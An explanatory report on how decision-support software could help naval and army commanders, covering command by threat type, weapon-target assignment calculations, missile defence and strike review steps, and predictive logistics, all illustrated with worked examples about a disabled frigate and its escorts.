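A single program could not easily serve every function in the table. The protection program must produce an answer before a missile arrives, even if that answer is slightly worse. The sustainment program can run overnight, and planners can question its assumptions in the morning.

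### Command by type of threat

Fleets complicate this scheme because they also delegate command by type of threat. In the composite warfare commander arrangement, the officer commanding a group of ships puts one subordinate in charge of fighting aircraft and missiles, another in charge of fighting surface ships, and another in charge of fighting submarines. These warfare commanders have authority for both attack and defence. Under "command by negation", they act without waiting for permission and keep their superior informed, and the superior steps in only to stop or change something. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes the arrangement as the framework for naval command during the Cold War, designed for quick reaction and survivability.

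The arrangement has never perfectly suited the equipment aboard ships. In *CWC Revisited* (1986), Captain P. J. Doerr of the US Navy considered the doctrine sound but expected a destroyer squadron commander to resist being told that his battle station was in the carrier. Most destroyers then had very limited command facilities. Software could ease that problem by giving a warfare commander the necessary display on a smaller ship, provided the ship has the data.

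Countering one threat takes several warfighting functions, and the same functions are used against other threats. An officer responsible for air defence uses intelligence to find an approaching bomber, fires to attack it and protection to stop its missiles. A tool built for one function therefore serves several warfare commanders, and one of its recommendations can affect them all.

Suppose the captain of one escort near the frigate commands the group's air defence and the captain of another commands its antisubmarine warfare. An intelligence application recommends sending the second escort 60 nautical miles north to look for the possible submarine. At 20 knots the trip takes three hours each way, plus the time spent searching. The escort's captain, as antisubmarine commander, can order this under delegated authority. But the ship carries 20 of the group's 40 air-defence missiles, so the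 air-defence commander has a strong interest in the decision. If the application sends its recommendation only to the antisubmarine commander, the air-defence commander may not learn of the plan until the escort has left.

The software should therefore list every officer whose forces a recommendation would use or expose, and identify which of them has authority to adopt it. Prompt notice is especially important under command by negation, because an officer can't object in time to an action he or she hears about afterwards.

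Fleet headquarters sit above this arrangement. DefenseScoop's *Updated information environment blueprint helping Navy architect maritime operations centers* (2025) explains that ships now have to fight across distances too great for carrier strike groups to do all the coordinating themselves, particularly in the Pacific. The Center for Maritime Strategy, a naval think tank, sees the value of combining data at fleet level but is wary of relying on headquarters ashore. It argues that navies came to use shore headquarters in a period without great-power threats, and that a command post at sea is less directly vulnerable to enemy action.

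Under *JP 3-32*, a task force commander can attack enemy warships, submarines and aircraft in the maritime area, an ability the manual describes as particularly important when communications fail. The fleet's applications for the seven functions may then be unavailable, but the warfare commanders still have their authority and whatever software is aboard.

### Where the functions collide

After drifting for 40 hours, the frigate will reach the edge of the range the coastal missiles are believed to have. Suppose nobody tows it and five missiles then attack. One escort fires two interceptors at each missile and destroys all five. This is a complete success for protection, but the escort has used half of its 20 interceptors. The approaching supply ship is listed as carrying fuel and a pump but no missiles, and warships usually have to return to port to reload interceptors like these. That leaves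 a sustainment shortage that can't be fixed at sea, and the convoy may get an escort with ten interceptors instead of 20.

Towing the frigate directly away from the coast might have avoided the attack. Ten hours at five knots would have put it 50 nautical miles farther out. The escort would have lost its freedom to manoeuvre during the tow but might have saved ten interceptors. A protection program that only ranks incoming missiles can't suggest a tow, because moving the frigate belongs to another function. Separate tools can therefore leave out the best option even if each one ranks its own options correctly.

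The fires cell might prefer to use an escort against the missile launchers on the coast, if the commander has authority to attack them. This could remove the danger at its source, but it would take the escort away from the frigate. If the other escort were towing, no ship nearby could manoeuvre freely to defend the group. However well the two programs exchange data, one escort can't do both jobs at once.

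Some conflicts arise within a single function. The supply ship takes three days to arrive and the repair takes another day, so the frigate can't move under its own power until the fourth day at the earliest. The convoy needs an escort that day, and the escort must leave earlier to get there. Guarding the frigate and guarding the convoy both count as protection. A program with one protection score could recommend either, depending on how its developers weighed a damaged warship against a group of merchant ships.

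These choices belong to the commander, who isn't always available. In the sample daily schedule in *JP 3-32*, the maritime commander holds one video conference with the task force commanders and sends them one message of intentions each day. This schedule works for plans several days ahead but is too slow for a conflict that arises an hour after the conference.

The commander can settle some conflicts in advance. For example, they might send a message that each escort should keep at least eight interceptors for the convoy, and the planning programs could treat that number as a limit. If a plan would break the limit, the software would pause for the commander's decision. During an attack, the limit should only produce a warning, because a captain must be able to fire the last eight interceptors to save the ship.

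### Separate tools or shared data?

One answer to these collisions is to keep a tool for each function and join them with an orchestration layer, as Captain Montgomery proposed. Specialists can choose the technique that suits their problem and test each tool for the kind of error it tends to make. A fault in the supply forecast need not stop the missile-defence program. The Navy can also connect older systems while it waits for replacements, which matters because it can't shut down its headquarters for a year.

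The weakness of this arrangement is that each tool may record the same facts differently. The protection program might count every interceptor in the launcher as available, while the sustainment program subtracts those due for inspection. If an orchestration layer receives 20 from one and 17 from the other, it has to determine which figure is right, because an average would match neither count.

The other answer is for all functions to share one data layer. Two Army colonels who designed the early NGC2 prototype set out to move each function off its own computer and then to get rid of the separate data models. At an exercise in March 2025, soldiers opened applications for intelligence, manoeuvre, fires, protection, sustainment, command and control, and "information advantage", all fed by the same data. Major General Ellis said that logisticians could now monitor the munitions of units in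 contact with the enemy in real time. Staff sections could also work farther apart, since they no longer had to be in the same command post to share information. The soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed were enthusiastic, but they had not yet used the system in the exercise's combat scenario.

Rear Admiral BryerJoyner made the Navy's case for standard data at a conference in April 2025. She said commanders may display information differently, but if each one picks the data for a given function, they will see different things and reach different conclusions. At the same event, Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, then the director of naval intelligence, acknowledged a tension between standardization and the way the Navy had built each center to suit its own fleet commander.

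Two operations centers with identical data can get different recommendations if their users set different goals. For SAILS, its project to combine data for its operations centers, the Navy asked companies for software that recommends where to send satellites, aircraft and ships. According to DefenseScoop, the Navy wanted users to be able to change the software's goals and limits in ordinary language. This is sensible, because a commander who expects submarines should be able to give them more weight. But because these settings can vary between centers, each recommendation should show the goals behind it.

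Programs that share the same data can still commit the same resources twice. Suppose the protection program plans to use up to 12 of an escort's interceptors to guard the frigate, while the convoy plan relies on the same escort arriving with 15. Both programs read the correct stock of 20, but together they have committed 27. To prevent this, the data layer would have to record reservations as well as stocks, and someone must be able to cancel a reservation when the situation changes.

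Shared data and orchestration therefore solve different problems, and the Navy's plans include both. Shared data should come before orchestration for resources that several functions use, such as missiles, fuel and ship time. If the counts of these resources conflict, an orchestration program may propose a compromise that no ship can carry out. Once the counts agree, the program can search for plans that satisfy several functions and show the commander when none exists. There is less reason to share every specialised record. The fires program needs an estimate of when the frigate can move, but not the vibration history of a pump.

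### Other services and allies use other lists

The US joint staff chose to use seven functions, and other organisations group the same work differently. Older US Army doctrine has six, according to The Lightning Press' *About the Warfighting Functions*. It treats information as an element of combat power that commanders apply through all six, and it uses "mission command" where the Navy has "command and control". NATO's joint doctrine adds an eighth function, civil-military cooperation, which covers dealing with civilian authorities and organisations. Canada uses five: command, sense, act, shield and sustain.

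The differences affect who first notices that two options conflict. Canada's "act" function covers much of what the US list divides between "fires" and "movement and maneuver". A Canadian staff might therefore weigh attacking the coast against towing the frigate within one function, while an American staff would have to bring two cells together.

Differing function labels also complicate data sharing in an allied force. If an American program files a report under "protection" and a Canadian program searches for "shield", the Canadian program will miss the report unless someone has matched the two labels. It is safer to label each entry by what it describes, such as an interceptor stock or a ship's position, and let each headquarters sort the entries into its own functions.

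## How does software recommend a defence or a strike?

Software recommends a defence by matching a limited number of interceptors to the missiles approaching a force, and recommends a strike by matching weapons to targets the force has chosen to attack. The calculations are almost the same, but the two tasks differ greatly in the time available, the checks before firing and the worst likely mistake.

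### From a radar echo to an interceptor

Suppose nobody tows the frigate. When the supply ship arrives after three days, the frigate has drifted to within 56 nautical miles of the coast, well inside the believed range of the missiles there. Three missiles now approach low over the sea at ten nautical miles a minute. An escort's radar picks them up at 20 nautical miles, so the crew has two minutes.

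The escort's crew and computers work through these steps:

1. Detection: the radar separates the missiles' echoes from those of waves, rain and birds.
2. Tracking: software links successive echoes and estimates each object's course and speed.
3. Identification: the system compares the object's speed, height and radio signals with those of known aircraft and missiles. It also sends an electronic query that a friendly aircraft would answer.
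4. Threat evaluation: software estimates which ship each missile will reach, how soon, and how serious the damage would be.
5. Weapon assignment: software proposes how many interceptors to fire at each missile.
6. Assessment: the radar shows which missiles are still flying, and the software evaluates those again.

Armed forces usually divide this work between several operators and computer systems, according to *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007). *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* describes a program that gives each aircraft a threat value for each asset the force is defending, then uses those values to propose engagements.

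A threat value can combine an estimate of how likely a weapon is to hit with a judgement of how much its target matters. A missile with a 50% chance of hitting a ship valued at 10 scores 5, and so does a missile certain to hit a ship valued at 5. Engineers can test the hit probability against evidence, but the commander has to set the ship's value because it reflects priorities. An officer who sees only the score can't tell whether to question the probability or the ship's value.

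If the escort launches its first interceptors 50 seconds into the two minutes, the missiles are nearly 12 nautical miles away, and the crew may have time to see the result and fire again. After 90 seconds, the missiles are five nautical miles away, and the crew probably has time for only one salvo. Weather also changes the time available. CIMSEC, the publication of the Center for International Maritime Security, describes 20 live-fire exercises in which the range at which a Navy radar began tracking a target varied by a factor of three to four. For the missiles in this example, a drop in tracking range from 40 nautical miles to ten would leave the crew one minute instead of four.

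Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, divided the time available to counter an incoming threat among the steps of the defence. The team, at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, then simulated human decisions under low stress, AI-assisted decisions under moderate stress and fully automated decisions under high stress. This is a sensible way to decide how much to automate. But the team left the timing of human decisions and the simulation of multiple engagements to future work, and both matter a great deal when several missiles arrive together.

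### Matching AI methods to the steps

Another team at the school, Johnson, Green and colleagues, divided the use of a weapon into 28 functions, from first detection to final evaluation, and examined which AI methods suit each one. Their paper is *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*. "Kill chain" is the military term for the whole sequence, which fails if any link fails.

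The team scored eight methods against each function on four questions: what form of answer the function needs, what training data exists, how well a user must be able to understand the reasoning, and how many input variables the function has. A method earned +1 if it suited the function well, 0 if it was usable but not ideal, and −1 if it was a poor fit. Clustering scored 4 for confirming that a weapon had hit, and neural networks scored −1.

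Only four methods ranked first for any function. Clustering groups similar observations. Association finds if-then rules in data. Logistic regression estimates the probability that something belongs to a category, and linear regression predicts a quantity. The table shows the results for functions that match the steps aboard the escort.

| Step | Function in the study | Best-scoring method |
|---|---|---|
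| Detection | Initial detection | Clustering |
| Tracking | Generate or update a track | Clustering |
| Identification | Identify | Logistic regression, association |
| Threat evaluation | Determine urgency, prioritise | Linear regression |
| Weapon assignment | Select an attack option | Logistic regression, association |
| Assessment | Confirm impact | Clustering |

These old and fairly simple methods did well partly because people can follow their reasoning. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are the team's own subjective judgements, so the table can guide what to test but does not measure accuracy. The scoring is also weak because a method that could not provide an explanation lost only a point, even where the team considered one mandatory, and could win that point back on another question.

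None of the eight methods is an optimiser. Logistic regression might estimate how likely an interceptor is to hit, but someone still has to divide a small stock of interceptors among several incoming missiles. Researchers have studied that allocation problem separately for decades.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

The textbook version asks for the plan with the smallest expected loss:

**minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ**

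- j stands for a threat, here one of the three missiles.
- i stands for a type of weapon.
- Vⱼ is the value of what the force loses if threat j gets through.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i stops threat j.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i that the plan fires at threat j. It must be a whole number, and the plan can't use more weapons than the force has.
- Π means "multiply over all the weapon types", which gives the chance that every weapon fired at the threat misses.
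- Σ means "add up over all the threats".

*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) gives this formula with different letters and a simpler one for identical weapons.

Suppose the three missiles are heading for the frigate, an escort and the supply ship. The staff has valued the frigate at 10 because saving it is the purpose of the operation. It has valued the escort at 6 and the supply ship, which has already handed over the pump, at 2. The escorts have time to launch only four interceptors, all at once. Each has a 0.7 chance of stopping the missile it is fired at and a 0.3 chance of missing. If two are fired at the same missile, the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

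There are 15 ways to divide four interceptors among three missiles. Sending two at the frigate's missile and one at each of the others gives an expected loss of 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3, or 3.3. The table compares this plan, 2-1-1, with three others. The last column shows the expected losses if the staff had valued the supply ship at 1.5.

| Interceptors for frigate, escort, supply ship | Expected loss, supply ship valued at 2 | Expected loss, supply ship valued at 1.5 |
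|---|---|---|
| 2-1-1 | **3.30** | 3.15 |
| 2-2-0 | 3.44 | **2.94** |
| 3-1-0 | 4.07 | 3.57 |
| 1-2-1 | 4.14 | 3.99 |

If the supply ship and its crew have a value of 2, the best plan fires at all three missiles. At 1.5, the best plan is 2-2-0, which sends the fourth interceptor to help the escort and none to help the supply ship. The missiles, the interceptors and their accuracy are the same in both cases. Someone may have entered the value days earlier, and an officer who accepts 2-2-0 during the attack may not realise that the plan depends on it.

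The switch comes at 1.8. Software could easily display that figure next to the recommendation, along with the runner-up plan and the ship that plan would leave undefended. This would let a commander judge beforehand whether the staff's values lead to acceptable plans, which is much easier than judging whether a supply ship is "worth" 1.5 or 2.

The best plan also depends on the hit probability. If each interceptor's chance of success is 0.65 instead of 0.7, the best plan becomes 2-2-0 even with the supply ship valued at 2. The difference is tiny, at 3.96 against 4.03. Nobody is likely to know an interceptor's performance against an unfamiliar missile that precisely. Software that displays one plan as "optimal" doesn't show the officer how close the alternatives are.

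The formula also assumes that misses are independent. Suppose the track has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case any interceptor following it will miss. Two interceptors would then both miss about 18% of the time, twice the calculated 9%, and a third relying on the same track would help less than the formula predicts.

The goal is also a choice. Norkin describes a version that maximises the probability of stopping every threat. With that goal, 2-2-0 scores zero because it fires nothing at one missile. The best plans fire at least one interceptor at each missile and have about a 45% chance of stopping all three, whichever missile gets the extra one. The ships' values no longer affect the answer. Another version sets a maximum risk for each threat. If the commander wants no missile to have more than a 10% chance of getting through, each missile needs two interceptors, so four are not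 enough. The software should then warn that no plan meets the limit.

### Why a real attack is harder

The textbook problem assumes that each track is an enemy missile, so its formula has no term for mistaking an airliner for a threat. The US cruiser Vincennes made that mistake in July 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Johnson and colleagues use the case to illustrate how difficult such decisions are under stress.

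A designer could add a penalty for shooting down an airliner. Suppose stopping a missile is worth 10 points and the penalty is 100. Firing then reduces the expected loss only if the chance that the track is hostile exceeds about 91%. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to about 99%. Setting the penalty is another value judgement, and a much harder one than valuing a supply ship. It may be better to leave the penalty out of the formula and require an officer to confirm the track's identity, if there is time.

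Enemies also deliberately make identification harder. Johnson (2019), in *Leveraging AI in Support of Decision Superiority*, says one way tactical decisions differ from civilian uses of AI is that an adversary tries to hide the facts and counter each action. A cheap decoy that looks like a missile can draw off an interceptor, and a ranking program trained on earlier decoys may not recognise new ones.

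Evidential methods can represent missing evidence more clearly than a single probability does, because they can give part of the weight to "unknown" instead of dividing it all between "hostile" and "friendly". *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report from Australia's defence research organisation, reviews one such method for ranking threats to ships. Officers are meant to consider its ranking alongside their own, which is useful if they have time for both. The software still needed more development, including a graphical interface.

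#### Saving interceptors for the next raid

The four-interceptor plan treats the attack as the last one. In practice, an interceptor that the escort fires today is missing from its launcher tomorrow. The best plans for different numbers of interceptors show what each one buys:

| Interceptors used | Best plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0-0-0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 1-0-0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 1-1-0 | 6.8 |
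| 3 | 2-1-0 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 2-1-1 | 3.3 |

The first interceptor reduces the expected loss by 7 and the fourth by only 1.4. Norkin includes the cost of each weapon in one version of the problem. If the staff guesses that another raid is likely and sets that cost at 1.5, the software will recommend 2-1-0, which saves the fourth interceptor but again leaves the supply ship undefended.

Some formulations don't allow an interceptor to be kept back. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) applies a large language model to assignments that change during an engagement, but its formula gives every interceptor exactly one target, so even a better language model couldn't recommend holding one in reserve.

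Firing a second interceptor only if the first misses, which officers call "shoot-look-shoot", saves interceptors without lowering the chance of stopping the missile. That chance is still 91%, but the crew uses an average of 1.3 interceptors instead of two. Against the five missiles in the earlier example, the crew would have used about 6.5 interceptors on average instead of ten. The crew needs enough time to check the result of the first shot, so detecting missiles earlier can save interceptors as well as help protect ships.

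Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that works for the Navy, put a prototype planning tool called HaSPAT aboard the cruiser USS Bunker Hill. The tool covers interceptors and "soft kill" measures, such as decoys and jamming. Before an attack, it estimates how well a ship's defences would perform. It also advises on how to balance the stock of weapons.

#### Many weapons on several ships

When all the interceptors are identical, software can find the best plan by assigning them one at a time, each to the missile where it reduces the expected loss most. This works because a second interceptor against the same missile always reduces the expected loss by less than the first.

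The simple procedure can fail when weapons differ. Suppose only two missiles are coming, one at the frigate and one at the escort, and the crews have one interceptor and the frigate's short-range gun. The interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping either missile. The gun has a 0.6 chance of stopping the frigate's missile and can't reach the other. The simple procedure assigns the interceptor to the frigate's missile, where it helps most. The gun can only fire at that same missile, so the escort is undefended and the expected loss is 7.2. Using the gun to defend the frigate and the interceptor to defend the escort reduces the expected loss to 5.8.

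The number of possible plans also grows quickly. Twenty different weapons and ten missiles allow 10²⁰ assignments, even if each weapon fires only once. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Many practical cases are still manageable. *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) found the best plan for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly the best for 200 of each within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov later developed a faster exact approach in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*. For a group as small as the frigate and its escorts, the calculation is unlikely to be the main difficulty. The identities, values and probabilities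 that go into it are harder to get right.

Two ships that choose targets separately may both fire at the same missile and leave another alone. A central computer can prevent this, but every ship then depends on its link to that computer. Mammadov and colleagues propose an alternative in which each ship calculates how much its next weapon would reduce the total loss and sends that number as a bid. The ships compare bids and resolve conflicts, and they can accept bids on different targets at the same time because those gains add together. The design limits radio traffic, which could reveal the ships' positions, and it performed better than two other distributed methods in simulations. It still requires every ship to use the same target values, because bids based on different versions of the commander's list aren't comparable.

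### The Navy's planning program

Much of a missile defence depends on where the ships are before anyone launches a missile. An escort between the coast and the frigate may have time for two rounds of fire, but only one if it is on the far side of the frigate. A planning program can spend hours comparing such positions, whereas the assignment program aboard ship has only seconds and must work with the ships where they are.

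The US Navy has had planning software of this kind for years. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) describes the Maritime Integrated Air and Missile Defense Planning System (MIPS) as an automated planning tool. The manufacturer's brochure, General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Maritime IAMD Planning Systems MIPS Datasheet*, advertises built-in wargaming that gives planners a level of confidence in each course of action and lets them try different attack schedules. MIPS's inputs include a prioritised list of defended assets. This list serves the same purpose as the values of 10, 6 and 2, so how a commander ranks ships and bases will influence where the software proposes to put the escorts.

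The Navy now wants to add AI through the Collaborative Integrated Air and Missile Defense Planning Program. In September 2025 the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) asked companies what they could offer. Shephard Media's *US Navy seeks AI software suppliers to bolster air and missile defence* describes the program as a planned suite of tools that will connect to several data sources and to tactical communications. The tools are meant to make planning faster and more effective.

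According to a summary of NAVWAR's *Request for Information*, the Navy is interested in AI for nearly every step of the staff's planning process, including realistic simulations with AI agents. An AI agent playing the enemy could run many more attacks against a plan than the staff's red cell has time for. But it could also keep repeating the same unrealistic tactic, which would make the plan look safer than it is. Officers would still need to play the enemy themselves, particularly to find tactics the agent doesn't use.

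The request was market research, so it shows what the Navy wants, not what any product can do. *Missile defense RFI on hold due to shutdown* (Shepherd, 2025) reported that the government shutdown put the request on hold in October. NAVWAR later extended the deadline to 30 January 2026.

### How a strike recommendation takes shape

The fires cell may want to attack the launchers on the coast before they fire at the frigate again. The mathematics carries over directly. Norkin shows that minimising the value of the targets that survive gives the same plan as maximising the value of those destroyed, so a defence program and a strike program can use the same solver. The steps around the calculation are different. Public accounts of targeting describe roughly this order:

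1. Detection: a satellite, drone or patrol aircraft finds what may be a launcher, and software or an analyst marks its position.
2. Nomination: an officer or a program proposes it as a target and explains how destroying it would serve the commander's purpose.
3. Review: intelligence staff check the identity, lawyers and operations officers check the law and the rules of engagement, and others check for civilians, friendly forces and protected sites nearby.
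4. Pairing: the staff matches the target with a weapon that can reach it in time, have the required effect and limit other damage.
5. Approval: an officer with the necessary authority accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. Only then does the order go out.

The order varies, and some steps overlap or repeat. For example, changing the weapon may require a new review, because a larger warhead endangers more people. Johnson and colleagues place "verify rules of engagement" after the selection of an attack option and immediately before "issue order". They also include "maintain track" as a step in the decision, because the target may move while people are deciding. An approval should therefore apply to a particular target, place, weapon and period, and expire if any of these changes.

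Software can help at every step. US forces have used the Maven Smart System for targeting in war, and the US Air Force's DASH trials have tested programs that generate attack options. During review, a program can search maps for hospitals or check whether a proposal lacks required evidence. Johnson and colleagues chose association, a method that finds if-then rules, for verifying rules of engagement. Such rules could flag a target inside a forbidden zone, but they are much less suited to judging whether a van beside the launcher belongs to its crew or to a family.

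Review is especially important after an automated search. Suppose a recognition program scans 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are launchers. It finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly marks 1% of the other vehicles as launchers. It therefore lists about 110 vehicles, over 90% of which are not launchers. A reviewer who knows only that the program is "95% accurate" could trust the list far too much.

Strikes usually allow more time than defence. The staff may have hours to check a fixed site, but perhaps only minutes to check a launcher that is about to move. In missile defence, waiting for more evidence can mean losing a ship. In a planned strike, the staff can often send another drone to check the target or cancel the attack, so they have less excuse for acting on a weak identification. Software that speeds up detecting targets and pairing them with weapons doesn't by itself speed up the review.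 If it sends 100 nominated targets an hour to a team that can properly examine 10, the team must skip some or examine each less carefully.

The most serious likely error is harming civilians because a target was misidentified, its recorded position was out of date, or nobody saw the civilians. A designer could include a penalty for civilian harm in the formula, like the one for the airliner. Suppose destroying the launcher is worth 10 points. One weapon has a 90% chance of success but would probably kill three civilians, while a smaller one has a 60% chance and would probably kill none. If the penalty is 0.5 points per death, the larger weapon scores 7.5 and the smaller scores 6, so the program recommends the larger. If the penalty is 2 points, the larger weapon scores only 3, and the program recommends the smaller.

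Such a number would hide a legal and moral judgement in a setting. The staff could instead exclude unlawful options before the software ranks the rest, then show each remaining option's expected civilian harm separately from its military value. The officer who approves the strike would have to decide knowing that the option with the better chance of destroying the launcher would probably kill three civilians.

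It also takes longer to assess the result of a strike than of a defence. The escort's radar shows within seconds whether a missile is still flying, but smoke, cloud or a decoy can hide the state of a launcher for hours. If the staff wrongly records the launcher as destroyed, the protection software may lower its estimate of incoming missiles and recommend releasing an escort to the convoy. The opposite error may lead the fires software to propose a second strike on a place where rescuers are now at work.

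## How does software recommend what to supply, repair and move?

A program that assigns interceptors can use only those already in the launchers. Getting them there in time is part of sustainment, which also covers fuel, spare parts and repairs. Predictive logistics uses records and forecasts to arrange supplies and repairs before a unit runs short or a machine breaks down. Olsen (2026) writes in *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* that the US Army's sustainment manual treats predictive logistics as a doctrinal imperative.

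### From a fuel gauge to a recommendation

The software works in four steps:

1. Record: crews and sensors report what a unit has used, what it has left and what condition its equipment is in.
2. Forecast: the program estimates how much the unit will use and which machines are likely to fail.
3. Compare: it sets the forecast against the available stocks and the ships, aircraft and lorries that could deliver more.
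4. Recommend: it proposes an order, a repair or a move, ideally with the latest time at which someone can still decide.

Olsen, an Army colonel, describes a recommendation a commander might see. At current consumption rates, Bravo Company will need fuel in 18 hours, so the software recommends placing fuel at a particular location beforehand. Suppose the company has 9,000 litres and burns 500 an hour. If a tanker lorry takes 12 hours to arrive, the commander has six hours to decide. But if the company attacks and burns 1,000 litres an hour, its fuel lasts only nine hours, and even a lorry sent immediately arrives three hours late. The forecast is then wrong, even though the fuel reading is accurate, because the program had no data on the attack.

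Supplying artillery with ammunition takes much more coordination. In the CSET paper *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) propose software that would forecast needs from the list of planned targets, check stocks, draft the order and plan the delivery. The Maven Smart System already holds the planned targets, but the stock figures come from units' status reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Other necessary facts are in spreadsheets and slides that small units keep for themselves.

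The proposed tool doesn't exist yet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect it to produce a delivery plan in minutes. They consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because companies such as UPS already solve similar scheduling problems every day. They acknowledge that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or in contested areas.

Recommendations about moving supplies depend heavily on the threat from the enemy. Suppose the supply ship carrying the frigate's pump can take a three-day route with a 10% chance of being sunk or a four-day route with a 2% chance. Software can calculate the times and estimate the risks, although the risk estimates will be much less certain. The commander still has to decide whether to delay the repair by a day to reduce the risk to the ship and its crew by eight percentage points.

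### Forecasting use and forecasting failure

Consumption forecasts estimate a total, such as the fuel a group of ships will burn this week. The program needs data on past use, current stocks, the number of ships and the planned operations. Many small errors cancel out in a total, so a fuel forecast for 50 lorries can be fairly good even if the forecast for each lorry is poor.

To forecast failures in a particular machine, the program needs its running hours, repair history and measurements such as temperature and vibration, along with records of similar machines that failed. These forecasts support condition-based maintenance, in which engineers repair a machine when its measurements show wear instead of after a fixed number of hours or a breakdown.

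Suppose a pump aboard one of the escorts vibrates at 4 millimetres a second. The reading has risen by 0.5 for every 100 hours of running, and engineers consider the pump unsafe at 7. If the trend continues, the pump will reach that limit in 600 hours, or 25 days of continuous running. If towing the frigate doubles the rate of wear, the pump will reach it in 12.5 days. A maintenance program therefore has to account for the tow, just as the fuel program had to account for the attack. Wear may also speed up near the end of a part's life, in which case a straight-line forecast will overestimate the time left.

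Failures are also hard to learn from because they are rare. If two of 100 pumps fail each month, a program that always predicts "no failure" is right 98% of the time but misses every failure. Good maintenance makes the data even scarcer, because crews replace many parts before it is clear how long they would have lasted. A useful test has to count both the failures a program caught and the healthy parts it recommended replacing.

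The decision to repair depends on the consequences of each choice as well as the forecast. If replacing the pump now takes the escort out of action for one day, and a failure at sea would take it out for ten, early replacement reduces the expected number of days lost when the chance of failure exceeds 10%. That threshold changes if the frigate needs the escort today.

### Forty interceptors

Suppose the frigate is still adrift and the missile attacks continue for days. The two escorts hold 40 interceptors between them and use an average of six a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much daily use varies) of three. They can't reload at sea, so the fleet commander has to order a replacement escort with full launchers, which takes four days to arrive. The commander wants a 95% chance that the interceptors last until the replacement arrives.

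Average use over four days is 24. The staff also needs a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations of the four-day total, because a normally distributed total has a 95% chance of staying below the average plus that margin.

If the days are independent, a heavy day doesn't make the next one more likely to be heavy, and some of the variation cancels out. The standard deviation for four days is 3 × √4, or 6, so the escorts need 24 + 1.645 × 6, or about 34 interceptors. An average day would reduce the stock from 40 to 34, so the software recommends waiting a day before ordering. It should check the stock again before then, because a heavy first day would mean ordering sooner.

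If heavy days always come together, light days don't offset them, so the standard deviation for four days is 3 × 4, or 12. The escorts then need 24 + 1.645 × 12, or about 44. They have only 40, so the order is already late.

| Assumption | Interceptors needed for 95% | Chance that 40 run out within four days | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days are independent | 34 | 0.4% | Wait one day |
| Heavy days come together | 44 | 9% | Order now; already late |

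Both rows have the same stock, average, standard deviation and delivery time. They differ only in the assumption about how one day relates to the next, and changing it reverses the advice. A commander who sees "order tomorrow" cannot notice this unless the software displays the assumption.

The order of the daily records can help in choosing between the assumptions. Daily use of 3, 9, 3, 9, 3 and 9 interceptors has the same average and standard deviation as 3, 3, 3, 9, 9 and 9, but any four consecutive days total 24 in the first sequence, while the last four total 30 in the second. A program that stores only the average and standard deviation loses this difference. But six days are too few to establish a pattern, and the enemy can change it. Independence is the more dangerous assumption here because an enemy who attacks in waves will produce runs of heavy days.

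The true correlation may lie between the two extremes. The escorts would need more than 40 if the correlation between each pair of days exceeded about 0.54, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together. If the commander accepted a 90% chance instead of 95%, the escorts would need just under 40 even with full correlation, and an order today would be on time. Software could show both figures and let the staff discuss whether attacks are likely to cluster.

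### What the Army and Navy are building

The Army wants its new command system, NGC2, to make such forecasts for whole divisions. Smith (2026), in *NGC2*, describes sustainment applications that would forecast resupply from the pace of operations, casualty rates, battle damage assessments and past consumption. They would draw on Maven and the Army's supply, personnel and finance systems. Other programs would plan loads and change delivery routes in response to threat reports and enemy drones.

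Smith, an Army colonel, lists slow equipping, older systems and cyber security as obstacles, but gives no measurements of forecast accuracy. Olsen says early experiments show that predictive tools can shorten decision cycles, but only when data from units are timely and reliable. He does not say by how much. Both articles date from January 2026, when Olsen still called NGC2 a prototype and expected a larger test of predictive logistics that summer. The articles are good evidence of what the Army wants, but not of how often its forecasts are right.

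Olsen also argues that logistics is a lower-risk place to build trust in AI because its decisions don't directly kill anyone. This is reasonable for office equipment or routine spare parts but less convincing for interceptors, because a ship that runs out of them may sink.

The U.S. Navy has put more money into building and repairing ships. Its *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) announced ShipOS, which uses Palantir's software to combine data from shipyards and suppliers and find bottlenecks. The Navy reported that a pilot at the submarine builder Electric Boat cut schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under ten minutes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, material reviews fell from weeks to under an hour.

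These are the Navy's own figures, and they measure how long it takes to make a plan or finish a review. A yard that can produce a schedule in ten minutes may still wait a year for a valve, so better measures would be the share of jobs finished on time and the number of days submarines spend waiting for parts. An earlier test will be whether the companies keep the software after the initial two-year contract, when they are supposed to pay for it themselves. A Palantir executive told Breaking Defense (2025) that "we have to prove the value". ShipOS is starting with submarine builders and their suppliers, so it offers little immediate help to a fleet commander with a disabled frigate.

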